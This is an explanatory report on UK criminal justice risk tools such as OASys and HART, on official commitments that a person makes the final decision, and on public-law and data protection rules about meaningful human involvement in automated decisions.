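# Human Judgement and Bias Reduction in UK Criminal Justice Algorithms

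## The tools and the decisions they inform

Police, probation and prison staff in the United Kingdom use risk tools, which are statistical models or scored checklists that estimate how likely a person is to offend or cause harm. The longest-established are in England and Wales, where His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS) and its predecessors have used the Offender Assessment System (OASys) since 2001. Police forces have tried their own machine-learning models, and some use facial recognition software to find wanted people. Officials defend these tools by saying that a person always makes the final decision and that designers and users take steps to reduce bias against social groups. Scotland and Northern Ireland have separate justice systems, and most of the published evidence comes from England and Wales.

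Some tools produce an actuarial score, a number calculated from weighted facts about a person without the assessor's opinion. Others rely on structured professional judgement, in which staff work through a fixed list of factors and then reach their own rating. OASys combines the two. *UK*, a 2025 article by the civil-liberties group Statewatch, reports 9,420 completed OASys assessments in one week of January 2025. The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management statistics quarterly* (2026) puts the number of people under probation supervision at 258,332 on 31 March 2026.

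### From arrest to release

When the police arrest a man of 24 for stabbing someone in a fight, the custody officer, usually a sergeant, decides whether to detain him and, after charge, whether to release him on bail. For a lesser offence, the police could divert him by offering a programme of support and conditions instead of prosecution. Durham police used the Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART), a machine-learning model that forecast who would reoffend within two years, to help custody officers choose people for such a programme. The force began using it in 2016 or 2017 and had stopped by 2021. Once the man reaches court, a judge or magistrates decide whether to grant bail. Statewatch lists bail among the decisions that OASys scores inform.

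If a court convicts a defendant, it can ask the Probation Service for a pre-sentence report. The CSA Centre's *What information does the Probation Service hold that may be useful?* explains that a probation officer interviews the defendant, draws on existing records, assesses the danger he poses to others and suggests the most suitable sentence. The judge or magistrates pass sentence. Court staff also use OASys to calculate scores for the likelihood of any reoffending, violence, the most serious offences and, for men with a sexual conviction, sexual offences. HMPPS's *Interim Guidance on Case Allocation processes* (2026) says that staff who have interviewed the defendant should use the fuller version of the serious-offence score whenever possible, because it has proved more reliable. When a court sentences a new defendant without a report, staff run a shorter calculation, and any risk level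 they record is only indicative until a supervising officer reviews the case.

For shorter sentences, the Sentencing Act 2026 has made the division of labour between probation staff and the courts unusually explicit. The Act creates a presumption in favour of suspending short prison terms, which a court can set aside if, among other things, it sees a significant risk of harm to a particular individual. The Probation Service (2026) told staff that reports would not recommend whether that exception applies. They will contain the same risk assessment as before, and the court will form its own opinion. The judge therefore cannot simply adopt a recommendation, though the risk assessment may still be much of the information available.

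Of all the steps on this path, deciding which team takes a case after sentence comes closest to being done by software alone. Staff used to answer a set of questions on a form, which HMPPS has since automated. Software now uses existing records to work out whether a case warrants enhanced or normal resources, and recalculates when a relevant entry changes. For prisoners, the result also helps to determine when responsibility passes from prison staff to community staff. Court teams remain responsible for the allocation, and HMPPS's *Case Allocation* (2026) provides for professional judgement on either side of a 3% threshold on the serious-offence score.

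In prison, staff acting for the governor set the man's security category, which determines the kind of prison that will hold him. A digital categorisation tool gives them a provisional category. HMPPS's *Violence in Prisons Estimator* describes a model that staff can also consult. It uses his age and previous behaviour in custody to estimate how many violent incidents he is at risk of being involved in over the next year. Staff read the estimate together with other data.

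The law fixes the release date for most prisoners. The Parole Board decides for people serving life and other indeterminate sentences, once they have served a minimum term, and for some people on fixed sentences, perhaps including this man. According to the Prison Reform Trust's *The Parole Board and parole reviews*, the Board must decide whether the risk has fallen far enough for staff to manage it safely in the community. Board members have their own handbook, the Parole Board's *Risk Assessment Guidance* (2024), which covers the current tools. Prison or probation staff calculate the scores, sometimes years before the hearing, and their mistakes can be carried into later assessments. One man serving a life sentence, quoted by Statewatch, compared his OASys record to a snowball that gathers inaccurate entries as it rolls. His account doesn't show how common such errors are, but the panel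 can only weigh the record it receives, even though it has full authority to decide.

On release the man is on licence, meaning under conditions. His probation practitioner decides how serious a risk he poses, what goes into the plan for managing it, and how to respond if he breaks a condition. The response can go as far as a return to prison. Practitioners have also taken over some decisions from the courts. According to Clinks, which represents charities working in criminal justice, practitioners have decided the nature, timing and intensity of rehabilitative work under a new Probation Requirement since October 2026.

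### How staff arrive at a score or a rating

To build an actuarial score, Ministry of Justice analysts take the records of a large group of people serving sentences, follow them for two years in the community, and look for facts that were more common among those who reoffended. They weight each fact by how strongly it is associated with the type of offence being predicted. Alcohol misuse, for instance, has a heavy weight for violence. For a new person, the software adds up the weights and converts the total into a percentage. HMPPS's *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020* (2026), the main manual for staff, acknowledges that this method cannot identify how a risk factor affects a particular individual, or what to do about it.

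The facts are either static or dynamic. Static factors are those nobody can deliberately change during a sentence, such as age at conviction, type of offence and the length and breadth of a criminal record. They usually have the strongest association with reoffending. Dynamic factors, which can change, include housing, employment, drug and alcohol use, attitudes and temper control. Most current predictors have a brief version, which needs only static factors, and an extended version, which adds dynamic factors when staff have the information. The score for serious violence falls with each month a person spends in the community without a new conviction or a return to custody, up to 36 months.

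The software calculates scores by fixed arithmetic, but some of the dynamic factors it uses depend on a practitioner's opinion. For example, a practitioner has to decide how poor someone's temper control is before the software can weight the answer. HMPPS tells staff that the serious-offence score can change with the way they score these questions.

In structured professional judgement, the assessor's view is the result. The OASys interview covers offending, accommodation, education and work, money, relationships, associates, drugs, alcohol, emotional wellbeing, thinking, attitudes and health. A separate instrument, the Spousal Assault Risk Assessment, is used in the same way for violence against partners. A fixed list makes it harder to overlook a factor, and the assessor can still consider how one factor affects another. But HMPPS admits that two assessors may rate the same person differently.

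### The OASys family in late 2026

HMPPS updated its predictors in early 2026 and gave them new names. Most published research uses the old ones.

| What it covers | Name before 2026 | Name in late 2026 | How staff obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | Offender Group Reconviction Scale (OGRS), version 3 | All Reoffending Predictor (ARP) | Calculated |
| Non-sexual violence, minor and serious | OASys Violence Predictor (OVP), version 1 | Violent Reoffending Predictor (VRP) | Calculated |
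| Serious non-sexual violence, such as murder or grievous bodily harm | Violence component of RSR | Serious Violent Reoffending Predictor (SVRP) | Calculated |
| Sexual offences by men with a sexual offending history | OASys Sexual Reoffending Predictor (OSP), two scales | Sexual Reoffending Predictor (SRP), two scales | Calculated |
| All serious violent and sexual offences | Risk of Serious Recidivism (RSR) | Combined Serious Reoffending Predictor (CSRP) | Calculated from the SVRP and SRP |
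| Serious harm to others | Risk of Serious Harm (RoSH) | Risk of Serious Harm (RoSH) | Judged by staff |

HMPPS states that CSRP is the new RSR, and *Artificial Intelligence in Probation* (McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2026) states that ARP is the new OGRS. The other pairings are inferences from what each score covers. For example, VRP predicts the same broad class of violence as OVP and has the same medium band of 30% to 59%.

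The change affected the tools as well as their labels. In *Revalidation*, a Ministry of Justice study of people in the system in 2018, Craik, Han and colleagues (2024) had pointed out two gaps in the old set. OGRS ignored dynamic factors, and OVP required a full OASys assessment, which many people never had. Each non-sexual predictor now has a brief and an extended version, which in principle closes both gaps. Tests of the predecessors, OGRS3 and OVP1, remain the natural starting point for judging this type of tool, but their results don't automatically apply to the 2026 versions.

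Craik and colleagues describe the old RSR as the sum of three percentages: serious violence, sexual offences involving contact, and offences involving indecent images. A man who scored 1.6%, 1.1% and 0.4% would have totalled 3.1%, putting him over the 3% line although no single score came near it. CSRP also combines serious violence with the two sexual scales for men with a sexual offending history. For anyone without such a history, it equals the serious violence score.

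The threshold for "high" also differs between scores. The high band starts at 60% for general violence and at 3% for serious reoffending, which is much rarer. The average CSRP score among people under supervision in the community was about 1.6% in June 2023. Most people scored below that, because a small group with much higher scores pulled the average up.

Unlike the actuarial scores, RoSH is a practitioner's judgement. Serious harm means a life-threatening or traumatic event from which recovery would be difficult or impossible. The practitioner starts with the actuarial scores, considers risk and protective factors in the individual case, judges how soon harm might occur, and assigns a level of low, medium, high or very high. The level affects supervision, monitoring and resource allocation. HMPPS gives the example of a prisoner, "Mr X", whose CSRP score is medium. He has been fighting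 in custody and has hidden a makeshift weapon in his cell. The score excludes both because neither led to a conviction, but the practitioner considers them and concludes that he could commit a serious offence at any time, wording that matches the definition of high risk.

All this still happens in OASys. A replacement, Assessing Risks, Needs and Strengths (ARNS), has been in development for some years. The justice minister Jake Richards told Parliament in October 2025 that practitioners in four probation regions were testing it and that parts would launch nationally from March 2026 (Richards (2025), in *Administration of Justice*). In July 2026 McClory-Tiarks and colleagues still expected the full replacement that year. But on the government's progress page, which has entries up to September 2026, HMPPS records the national launch of only one part, the Sentence Plan, in April. The staff guidance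 of early 2026 requires practitioners to calculate scores and record RoSH levels in OASys. The two systems therefore probably overlap in late 2026, with planning moving to ARNS and risk assessment remaining in OASys.

Sources disagree on whether OASys counts as artificial intelligence. Statewatch says it does, while McClory-Tiarks and colleagues class it as a statistical system and contrast it with AI. The label matters little here, since a score from a simple weighted sum can influence a judge or a parole panel as much as one from a complicated model.

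### What the scores predict, and how to test them

These tools predict only proven reoffending, which means a new offence, normally within two years, for which the person later receives a sanction. The sanction is usually a conviction, though cautions also count. The data omit offences that nobody reports or that the police cannot prove. HMPPS warns staff that this is often the case with domestic abuse, and that a plea bargain can make a serious act look less serious.

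The Ministry of Justice's *Justice in numbers* (2026) gives a proven reoffending rate of 30.1% for the group followed from the last quarter of 2024. The invented example below uses a similar rate. In it, a tool gave each of 100 people one of three scores two years ago.

| Score | People | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| 30% | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| 70% | 20 | 14 | 6 |
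| Total | 100 | 30 | 70 |

To act on such scores, an agency needs a threshold at which it starts to treat people differently. For example, according to a briefing from the office of Bedfordshire's police and crime commissioner (Bedfordshire PCC, 2025), an OGRS score of 50% to 74% was one of several ways to meet the risk criteria for the moderate-intensity version of Building Choices, a rehabilitation programme.

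Suppose the agency in the example flags as high risk everyone who scores above 50%. It flags 20 people, of whom 14 reoffend. The other six, who do not reoffend, are false positives. Of the 80 people it does not flag, 16 reoffend, and these are false negatives. Lowering the threshold to 20% reduces the false negatives from 16 to four but raises the false positives from six to 34. The choice of threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which the table does not measure.

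Calibration is how closely predicted rates match the rates later observed. The invented tool is perfectly calibrated, because 10% of those who scored 10% reoffended, and the rates also match for every other score in the table. If it had halved everyone's score, it would have predicted 15 reoffenders instead of 30 and been poorly calibrated.

Its ranking of people would have been just as good, however. Statistical discrimination, which is different from unlawful discrimination, measures how good that ranking is. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, counting ties as half. For this table it is about 77%, or 0.77 on the usual scale, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Craik and colleagues use a version that also takes account of how soon people reoffend. A tool can do well on overall prediction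 and fail on ranking, or the reverse. For example, if it gave all 100 people a score of 30%, its overall prediction would be exactly right but its ranking would be worthless.

Even a tool that does well on both tests leaves a great deal of uncertainty about any one person, especially when the offence is rare. If CSRP is perfectly calibrated, only three in 100 people who score 3%, the bottom of the high band, will receive a sanction for a serious offence within two years.

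## Why a person is required to make the final decision

Officials address the uncertainty about any one person by treating a score as advice, which a member of staff weighs before making the decision. Police chiefs, the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice have all committed to this position, some in firmer terms than others.

### What officials have promised

The police commitment dates from September 2023, when all members of the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC) endorsed its *Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Policing* (2023). Anyone who develops or uses AI in policing must give "due regard" to the covenant's principles, which means they must consider them seriously but do not always have to follow them. According to UKAuthority's *Police adviser publishes principles for use of AI*, chief constables and elected police and crime commissioners are responsible for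 upholding the principles. A year later, Alex Murray, the police chiefs' lead on AI, promised the public in the NPCC's *Policing will always use Artificial Intelligence responsibly* (2024) that crimes such as domestic abuse would always need a trained officer to make the final decisions, and "that will never change".

The College of Policing sets professional standards for forces in England and Wales. Its *Data ethics principles* require a human to make the final decision whenever staff use information from a data-driven technology and the outcome could affect individuals, groups or communities. Its *Deciding when to use AI* (2025) adds that this person should be aware of the technology's risks and limitations.

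Ministers have described the covenant in stronger terms than "due regard". In *Crime and Policing Bill*, a letter to a fellow member of the House of Lords, Katz (2026) wrote on the government's behalf that the covenant "explicitly requires" forces to make sure officers exercise independent professional judgement and do not accept AI outputs uncritically. The Home Office factsheet *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (UK government, 2026) puts more weight on responsibility, stating that it should be clear who answers for a system's performance and for how staff use its output. PoliceAI, a new national centre, will test products and advise forces, but operational decisions will stay with chief officers.

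The Ministry of Justice's *AI action plan for justice* (2025) is the main statement for prisons, probation and the courts. It says AI should "support, not substitute, human judgment", and the department describes its actuarial tools as supporting "human-led assessments" of reoffending risk. The courts service, HMCTS, is more guarded in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026). It undertakes that AI will not make decisions where human oversight is essential, but this leaves open which decisions those are.

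The Ministry of Justice has also acknowledged that the line between supporting a decision and making it may become harder to draw. Its blog post *What Does a Human-Centric Approach to AI Mean* says that AI can increasingly take on parts of professional judgement itself. The Ministry's action plan envisages software that generates risk scores that change over time, writes rehabilitation plans and recommends support. A probation officer could keep the power and duty to make the final decision, whatever the tool recommends, and still do little more than approve a plan that software had written.

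These documents mostly state the rule without arguing for it. The argument, pieced together from public law and academic work, has five premises:

1. The law gives the decision to an office-holder, who must not follow a rule or score mechanically.
2. A score describes a group of similar people, while the decision concerns one person.
3. Staff know relevant facts that the tool lacks.
4. Someone must be answerable for the decision and able to give reasons.
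5. A person can catch the tool's errors.

The points about legal authority, individual treatment and answerability concern legitimacy, meaning whether the state is entitled to treat someone in this way. They would still hold if a tool predicted better than every custody officer. The claim that a person catches errors is different, because evidence could show that adding a person does not improve decisions. The extra knowledge that staff have is relevant to both legitimacy and the quality of decisions. It may be unfair for staff to ignore a relevant fact, but only evidence can show whether they use it well.

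### The law against deciding in advance

Parliament usually gives a power to the holder of an office, such as a custody officer, a judge or a minister. If the statute leaves that person a choice, the courts expect them to actually make it. Office-holders "fetter" their discretion when they commit to a rule in advance and refuse to consider exceptions.

The leading case on whether officials may follow a fixed policy is *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970). British Oxygen had spent millions of pounds on gas cylinders and applied to the Board of Trade for investment grants. The Board refused because its policy was to give no grants for items that cost less than £25, and each cylinder cost about £20. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held that a department with a great many applications may adopt a policy, even a precise one, provided that it remains willing to listen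 to anyone with something new to say. It upheld the refusal because officials had listened to British Oxygen.

In *ex parte Venables* (1997), the Home Secretary had set a minimum of 15 years' detention for two boys who had killed a toddler, James Bulger, when they were ten. Under his policy, their progress in custody could not shorten that period. A majority of the House of Lords held the policy unlawful because Parliament had given him a continuing discretion over children in detention, and he had excluded facts relevant to it.

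Neither case involved a risk tool, but the reasoning transfers fairly easily. A custody sergeant may read a score, give it weight and usually act on it, but a sergeant who refused bail to everyone scoring above 60%, whatever their solicitors said, would probably be making the Home Secretary's mistake. HART's developers seem to have had this rule in mind. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018), written partly by members of the HART project, stated that custody officers would keep their discretion and that the model would not fetter their options. Its checklist for police forces, ALGO-CARE, starts with the word "advisory" and includes a question about whether a human officer still has a genuine decision to make.

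A sceptic could reply that this protection is weak. A court would struggle to fault an officer who listens to everyone and then follows the score every time. Parliament can also remove the discretion altogether, as it did when it fixed the release date for most prisoners. On this view, the rule describes current law but doesn't explain why a person ought to decide.

The reason for the rule is that nobody who writes a policy can foresee every case. The duty to listen gives a suspect or prisoner at least one point at which new information can change the result. Fixed release dates don't really undermine this, because they follow from a sentence that a judge passed after hearing from the defendant. If a score alone determined whether someone stayed in prison, the decision would not rest on such a hearing.

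### One person and a group

*Risk assessment tools in policing contexts* (Kent, Fazel and colleagues, 2026) points out that a score can never predict what one individual will do, because it comes from other people's records. Converting a score into a label such as "high risk" loses more information. If the medium band starts at 30, a man who scores 29 and a man who scores 30 get different labels for almost the same risk. A person who sees the scores can treat the two men alike.

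Risk ratings based on groups are often a poor guide to what one person will do. *Algorithmic risk assessment tools in criminal justice*, evidence submitted to a public inquiry by Douglas, Davies and colleagues, draws on a review of 73 samples covering 24,827 people. It reports that, with most tools, more than half of those rated high risk do not go on to offend. An officer who treated a high-risk rating as a prediction that a particular person would offend would usually be wrong.

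But people generalise too. At the Joint Committee on Human Rights' oral evidence session *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2025), the MP Sir Desmond Swayne asked whether any of this was new. He said social scientists had always used large numbers to predict behaviour and eliminate individual caprice, and machines simply did it faster. A probation officer who thinks "I've seen his type before" is also reasoning from a group, but a smaller one that she remembers unevenly.

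Ellen Lefley, a lawyer at the law reform charity JUSTICE, said that AI gives generalisations a "veneer of neutrality". She also said that public law requires a decision about an individual to be based on that individual's circumstances. Officials may use statistics, but they must combine them with facts about the person and cannot decide criminal liability or sentencing on statistics alone.

Her answer is most convincing for guilt and punishment, which depend on what somebody did, and less complete for risk. Nobody can observe the future, so any estimate of risk, whether by a computer or a probation officer, has to draw on what other people have done. Someone who considers the individual case can check whether the person being assessed resembles the group on which the score is based, using facts the tool doesn't have.

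### What staff know and the tool does not

HART lacked criminal records that a custody officer could look up. Its designers built it from about 104,000 custody events between 2008 and 2012, using 34 predictors that mostly described past offending. Oswald and colleagues explain that it drew only on Durham police's own records, with no data from other local agencies, other forces or the national police databases. A man with a short record in Durham and a long one in Newcastle could therefore get the same forecast as a man with a short record everywhere.

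More data would not fix every weakness of algorithmic tools. *Transparency, Governance and Regulation of Algorithmic Tools* (Zilka, Sargeant and Weller, 2022), a survey of UK systems, lists a lack of contextual understanding and common sense among their main drawbacks. Kent and colleagues give the example of someone whom a gang is targeting, which could change his risk overnight without appearing in any criminal record.

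The best-known argument against letting staff act on such knowledge comes from Christopher Slobogin, an American law professor. Kent and colleagues summarise his 2021 argument that if researchers have properly validated a tool, staff should not override its result in either direction. Staff intuitions about risk often rest on facts the tool has already taken into account, he argues, so adjusting the score makes it less accurate and defeats the purpose of having the tool.

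Suppose a custody officer raises the risk rating of a 19-year-old with six arrests because young men with similar records tend to reoffend. If the tool already includes age and arrests, the officer has counted both facts twice, and the new rating is too high. The officer might also react to something the tool leaves out that has no connection with reoffending, such as a sullen manner in interview.

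Seena Fazel, an Oxford psychiatrist, and his colleagues take the opposing view, that tools should assist professional decisions and not replace them, because a tool will always miss some facts about individuals. Fazel has helped to develop a risk tool himself, so he is not opposed to prediction. He also belongs to the Kent group, which took a position between the two. The group holds that every tool should allow overrides, but that staff should use them only for circumstances the tool does not capture and should write down their reasons. Staff therefore need to know which facts the score already includes.

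Slobogin's argument against overrides is strong when an officer reweighs facts the tool has already used, but much weaker when the officer has learned something new. Studies of real overrides would need to test whether staff can distinguish these cases under pressure. His argument also applies only to a well-validated tool. Kent and colleagues found no evidence that OASys had been independently evaluated, and noted that its developers had co-written much of the published research. This makes a ban on overrides harder to justify in England and Wales than Slobogin's argument alone would suggest, though it doesn't show that OASys predicts badly.

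### Someone to answer for the decision

A prisoner whom the Parole Board refuses to release will want to know why, and may want to challenge the answer, so someone has to be responsible for the decision. In policing, a chief officer is responsible for introducing a tool, and the officer who uses it is responsible for what happens to a particular suspect. Katz wrote that a planned public register would name an accountable officer for each AI system in use.

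The reasons for a complicated model's output are hard to work out. HART contained more than 4.2 million decision points, each dependent on the ones before it. Oswald and colleagues thought that the police could publish them all, but that understanding them would take a huge amount of time and effort. A custody officer can at least give a reason for detaining someone, such as that he threatened the witness again that morning.

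An officer can sincerely explain a decision and still leave out what actually influenced it. Kent and colleagues describe the bias in unassisted human judgement as "inscrutable", and they cite research in which assessments varied with the assessor's politics and with the gender and ethnicity of both the assessor and the person assessed. They also cite a 2011 study in which judges made more favourable decisions shortly after a meal break. Critics of that study have pointed out that the cases did not come up in random order, which could explain part of the pattern, but the general point does not depend on it.

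A simple tool is easier to inspect. Developers of a regression model, the type of weighted formula used in OASys, can report how much each fact contributes to a score. Researchers can run the formula on thousands of past cases and count its mistakes. Comparable records of unaided human judgement are rare. Douglas and colleagues state that human judgement is typically more biased and less accurate than the tools, but that claim needs separate evidence.

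Transparency is a weak argument for requiring a human decision-maker, and answerability is a stronger one. A court or a manager can cross-examine an officer, discipline them or persuade them to think again. None of this is possible with a formula, although an auditor can examine it. Answerability does not excuse human bias, and it gives police and probation managers no reason to check their staff's decisions less carefully than they check the software. Kent and colleagues recommend that oversight committees track how often staff override a tool and in which direction.

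Answerability also does little for people who don't know there is something to question. Lefley told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that people have a legal right to information about a decision taken by automation, but no equivalent right when AI merely feeds into a process that has a human in it. Adding a person to the process can therefore deprive a suspect of the information he would need to complain about the tool. The defect lies in the disclosure rules, and Parliament could fix it without handing any decisions to software.

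### Whether people catch mistakes

The officer making the final decision had mistakes to catch, since more than a third of HART's forecasts were wrong when researchers tested it on custody records from 2013. Its designers had also deliberately made it more likely to overestimate risk, which they preferred to missing a dangerous person. Officers could allow for this if they knew about it, but otherwise they might add their own caution to the caution already built into the forecast.

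Staff who can reject wrong forecasts can also reject correct ones, so this power does not guarantee fewer mistakes. In the invented example of 100 people, the agency flagged 20 as high risk, and 14 of those reoffended. If staff review the 20 and remove the flag from ten, choosing no better than chance, they will on average clear three people who would not have reoffended and seven who would. The total number of mistakes then rises from 22 to an average of 26. To keep the total from rising, at least five of the ten must be people who would not have reoffended.

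Most flags for rare and serious offences are false positives, so removing almost any of them reduces the number of mistakes. But a single wrong removal could lead to a death, so counting errors is not enough to show whether the reviewers have helped.

When Durham police used the first version of HART, custody officers had to record their own forecast alongside the model's. Oswald and colleagues report that officers and the model agreed only 55.5% of the time. Officers avoided both extremes and chose moderate risk in 61.4% of cases. They were evidently not just copying the model, at least in this exercise. But the figures do not show who was right when the two disagreed, and the officers' preference for moderate risk is not evidence that they could spot the model's errors.

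Outside a trial, staff may find it harder to disagree with a tool. They may show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. Kent and colleagues warn that a tool can seem objective and authoritative, and that staff may feel unable to depart from it when the stakes are high. Fear of blame probably adds to the pressure. Douglas and colleagues point out that the public is often outraged when someone rated low risk goes on to offend. A person held unnecessarily attracts much less attention, partly because nobody can prove what they would have done if released. An officer concerned about their career therefore has more reason to correct a score that looks too low than one that looks too high.

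Officials mostly respond to such concerns with training. The Ministry of Justice writes that meaningful human control requires people who understand algorithms and their risks, can balance AI advice against context, and can raise problems clearly. In the same document, it reports that 36% of its staff lack confidence in using digital tools, and that even fewer have knowledge of AI. For the police, Katz promised training on the limits of AI systems, how bias arises and how to evaluate outputs critically. These plans are sensible, but with them officials in effect admit that giving a person the final decision is not enough to make that person a good check on a tool.

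### Decisions that should have no score

Oswald and colleagues argue that some decisions affect society and individual welfare so deeply that an emerging technology should not influence them at all. Their examples are decisions that may affect the right to life, under Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, or the fundamentals of a fair trial. For these decisions, they disagree with the official position, which assumes that advice does no harm as long as somebody is free to reject it. Their view carries some weight because two of them, Sheena Urwin of Durham Constabulary and Geoffrey Barnes of the University of Cambridge, worked for the institutions that developed HART.

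The College of Policing directs forces to government advice against using AI on its own in high-risk, high-impact situations. Oswald and her colleagues go much further and would rule out its use even alongside a person. Their reasoning makes sense if automation bias is real, because an officer who has seen an algorithm's score cannot easily ignore it.

The right to life, however, can also be a reason to use a tool. Article 2 also obliges the police to take reasonable steps to protect someone from a real and immediate threat to their life. If a tool could identify more of the people in danger, refusing to consult it might lead to deaths. Kent and colleagues similarly argue that an imperfect tool is often better than none, since the police have to assess risk somehow. The case for exclusion is therefore strongest while a tool is new and its error rates are uncertain, and for questions such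 as guilt, to which a forecast is irrelevant.

UK practice is inconsistent about which decisions algorithms may inform. When Zilka and colleagues surveyed the system in 2022, the Crown Prosecution Service made charging decisions without algorithmic help and had published no plans to predict risk or the chances of a conviction. By then, Durham police had already used HART forecasts to help decide which suspects could avoid a charge.

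## When human involvement counts as meaningful in law

A custody officer can have full authority to reject a tool's recommendations but never use that authority. An officer who simply follows the tool may break the public-law rule against fettering discretion. The separate test in data protection law is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the particular decision. If nobody was, the law treats the decision as automated, regardless of who signed it, and the person affected usually gains certain rights.

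These rules come in two versions. The UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) covers most organisations, including banks, employers and benefit offices. Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 covers police, prisons and probation when they use personal data for law enforcement, which includes preventing crime and carrying out sentences. A police force follows the UK GDPR when it uses software to sift job applicants, but Part 3 when it sifts suspects this way.

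### The end of the general bar

Until February 2026, section 49 of the *Data Protection Act 2018* barred police from taking a "significant decision" solely by automated processing unless a law required or authorised it. A decision was significant if it had an adverse legal effect on someone or otherwise significantly affected them. Where a law did authorise automation, section 50 required the force to tell the person in writing as soon as reasonably practicable. The person then had a month to ask for a reconsideration, or for a new decision that was not solely automated, and the force had a month to comply and report the outcome.

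Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced those provisions with sections 50A to 50D and removed the general bar. A force still needs a legal power to make the decision, but it no longer needs a law that lets it automate it, unless the data is sensitive. If the force does automate the decision, it must provide safeguards.

The old sections did not define a solely automated decision, but the new ones define it as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone or predict their behaviour and includes calculating a risk score.

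| | Part 3 before 5 February 2026 | Part 3 since then | UK GDPR since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solely automated significant decisions | Unlawful unless a law required or authorised them | Lawful with safeguards | Lawful with safeguards |
| Effects that count | Adverse legal effects, or any other significant effect | Adverse legal effects, or similarly significant adverse effects | Legal or similarly significant effects, good or bad |
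| Extra condition for sensitive data | None in sections 49 and 50 | Explicit consent, or a law that requires or authorises the decision | Explicit consent, or a contract or law together with a substantial public interest |
| Exemption from the safeguards | None in section 50 | Available for five reasons, if a person reconsiders the decision | None in the article on safeguards |

The word "adverse" makes the police rules in Part 3 narrower than the general ones. If software offers one suspect a place on a diversion programme and refuses another, only the refusal is likely to count. Other decisions are harder to classify. If probation software assigns a case to enhanced resources, for example, the person may get both more help and more supervision.

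The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 6) Regulations 2026* (2026) brought the whole of section 80 into force on 5 February 2026, although ministers could have started the general rules and the police rules on different dates. Subsection 1 amends the general rules in the UK GDPR, and subsection 3 amends the police rules in Part 3. The old safeguards still apply to authorised automated decisions made before that date.

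### Sensitive data, safeguards and the police exemption

Sensitive data includes information about ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, as well as biometric data that identifies someone. If an automated decision is based even partly on such data, the police need either a law that requires or authorises the decision or the person's explicit consent to the use of all the data behind it. Few suspects can consent freely, so in practice the old prohibition still largely applies to these decisions. OASys assessments cover health and emotional wellbeing, so an automated decision based on a full assessment would probably need legal authority, though one based only on age and criminal record might not. Parliament did not specify how precise the authorising law has to be, and a court may have to decide that.

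If a significant decision is solely automated, section 50C requires the force to give the person information about it and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Unlike the old section 50, it sets no deadlines.

The data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has explained in draft what the same four safeguards for automated decision-making (ADM) mean under the UK GDPR. Its *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) calls for an explanation of the individual result, including the factors that contributed to it. A general description of the system is not enough. The reviewer needs all the data the software used and must consider any new evidence from the person affected. Organisations have a month to respond, or up to three if the request is complex.

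The ICO also distinguishes human intervention, which happens on request after an automated decision, from human involvement, which happens during the decision-making. A suspect's right to ask a sergeant for a review therefore does not turn an automated decision into a human one.

Police can withhold all four safeguards in some cases, provided that they reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable and a person has a meaningful part in the reconsideration. They may do so to avoid obstructing an inquiry, to avoid prejudicing the prevention or investigation of crime or the execution of penalties, or to protect public security, national security or other people's rights. For example, if software puts a suspected drug dealer on a list for repeated stops, and telling him would reveal an investigation, the force need not inform him or hear from him.

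The government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes these reasons as limited, but they include preventing and investigating crime, which is most of what the police do. The real limit is the condition that the exemption must be "required", which a force cannot meet just by finding the safeguards inconvenient. Even so, reconsidering a decision in private protects a suspect less than letting him challenge it, because he cannot point out that the software has confused him with his brother, and the decision can take effect before anyone looks at it. Section 50C contains no duty to tell him later.

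### What the regulator looks for

Parliament did not define "meaningful". The fullest official account is another part of the ICO's draft guidance of 31 March 2026, ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It states that the person involved should:

- assess and review the decision at a point when this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision;
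- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks;
- take into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

The list is not exhaustive, and the ICO expects reviewers to apply it to every decision about a person. Checking a sample is not enough, because decisions outside the sample get no human involvement. The review must also come before the organisation applies the decision, and the organisation should record how the reviewer took part.

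Designing the system or entering data for it to process does not count as involvement. This could matter for the OASys scores that depend partly on practitioners' answers. Typing in a date of birth is plainly data entry. Rating someone's temper control takes judgement, but about one input and not the final decision.

A force can prove authority and training with a job description and a certificate. It is much harder to prove that an officer weighed the case, and organisations are poor judges of this in their own work. When the ICO examined automated recruitment, most employers told it that their tools only supported decisions, since managers made the final selection. ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports evidence to the contrary, as managers facing a high volume of applications concentrated on the best scores and were unlikely to look at the rest. Police work differs from hiring, but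 custody officers on a Saturday night are also short of time.

Under the 2025 Act, a decision by the intelligence services counts as entirely automated only if the process includes no opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence it. An unused opportunity would therefore be enough to take a decision outside the intelligence services' rules on automated decisions. For the police, Parliament required meaningful involvement instead, which suggests that an officer's unused power to reject a decision is not enough under Part 3.

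### How far the guidance applies to police

The criteria are still provisional. The ICO (2026) consulted on the draft guidance until 29 May, and its list of forthcoming guidance in *Technology* schedules the final version for winter 2026. Regulations that came into force on 12 May also require the ICO to prepare a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions (Arnold & Porter, *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice*, 2026). Neither the final guidance nor the code seems to have been published by mid-November. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still describes the guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming.

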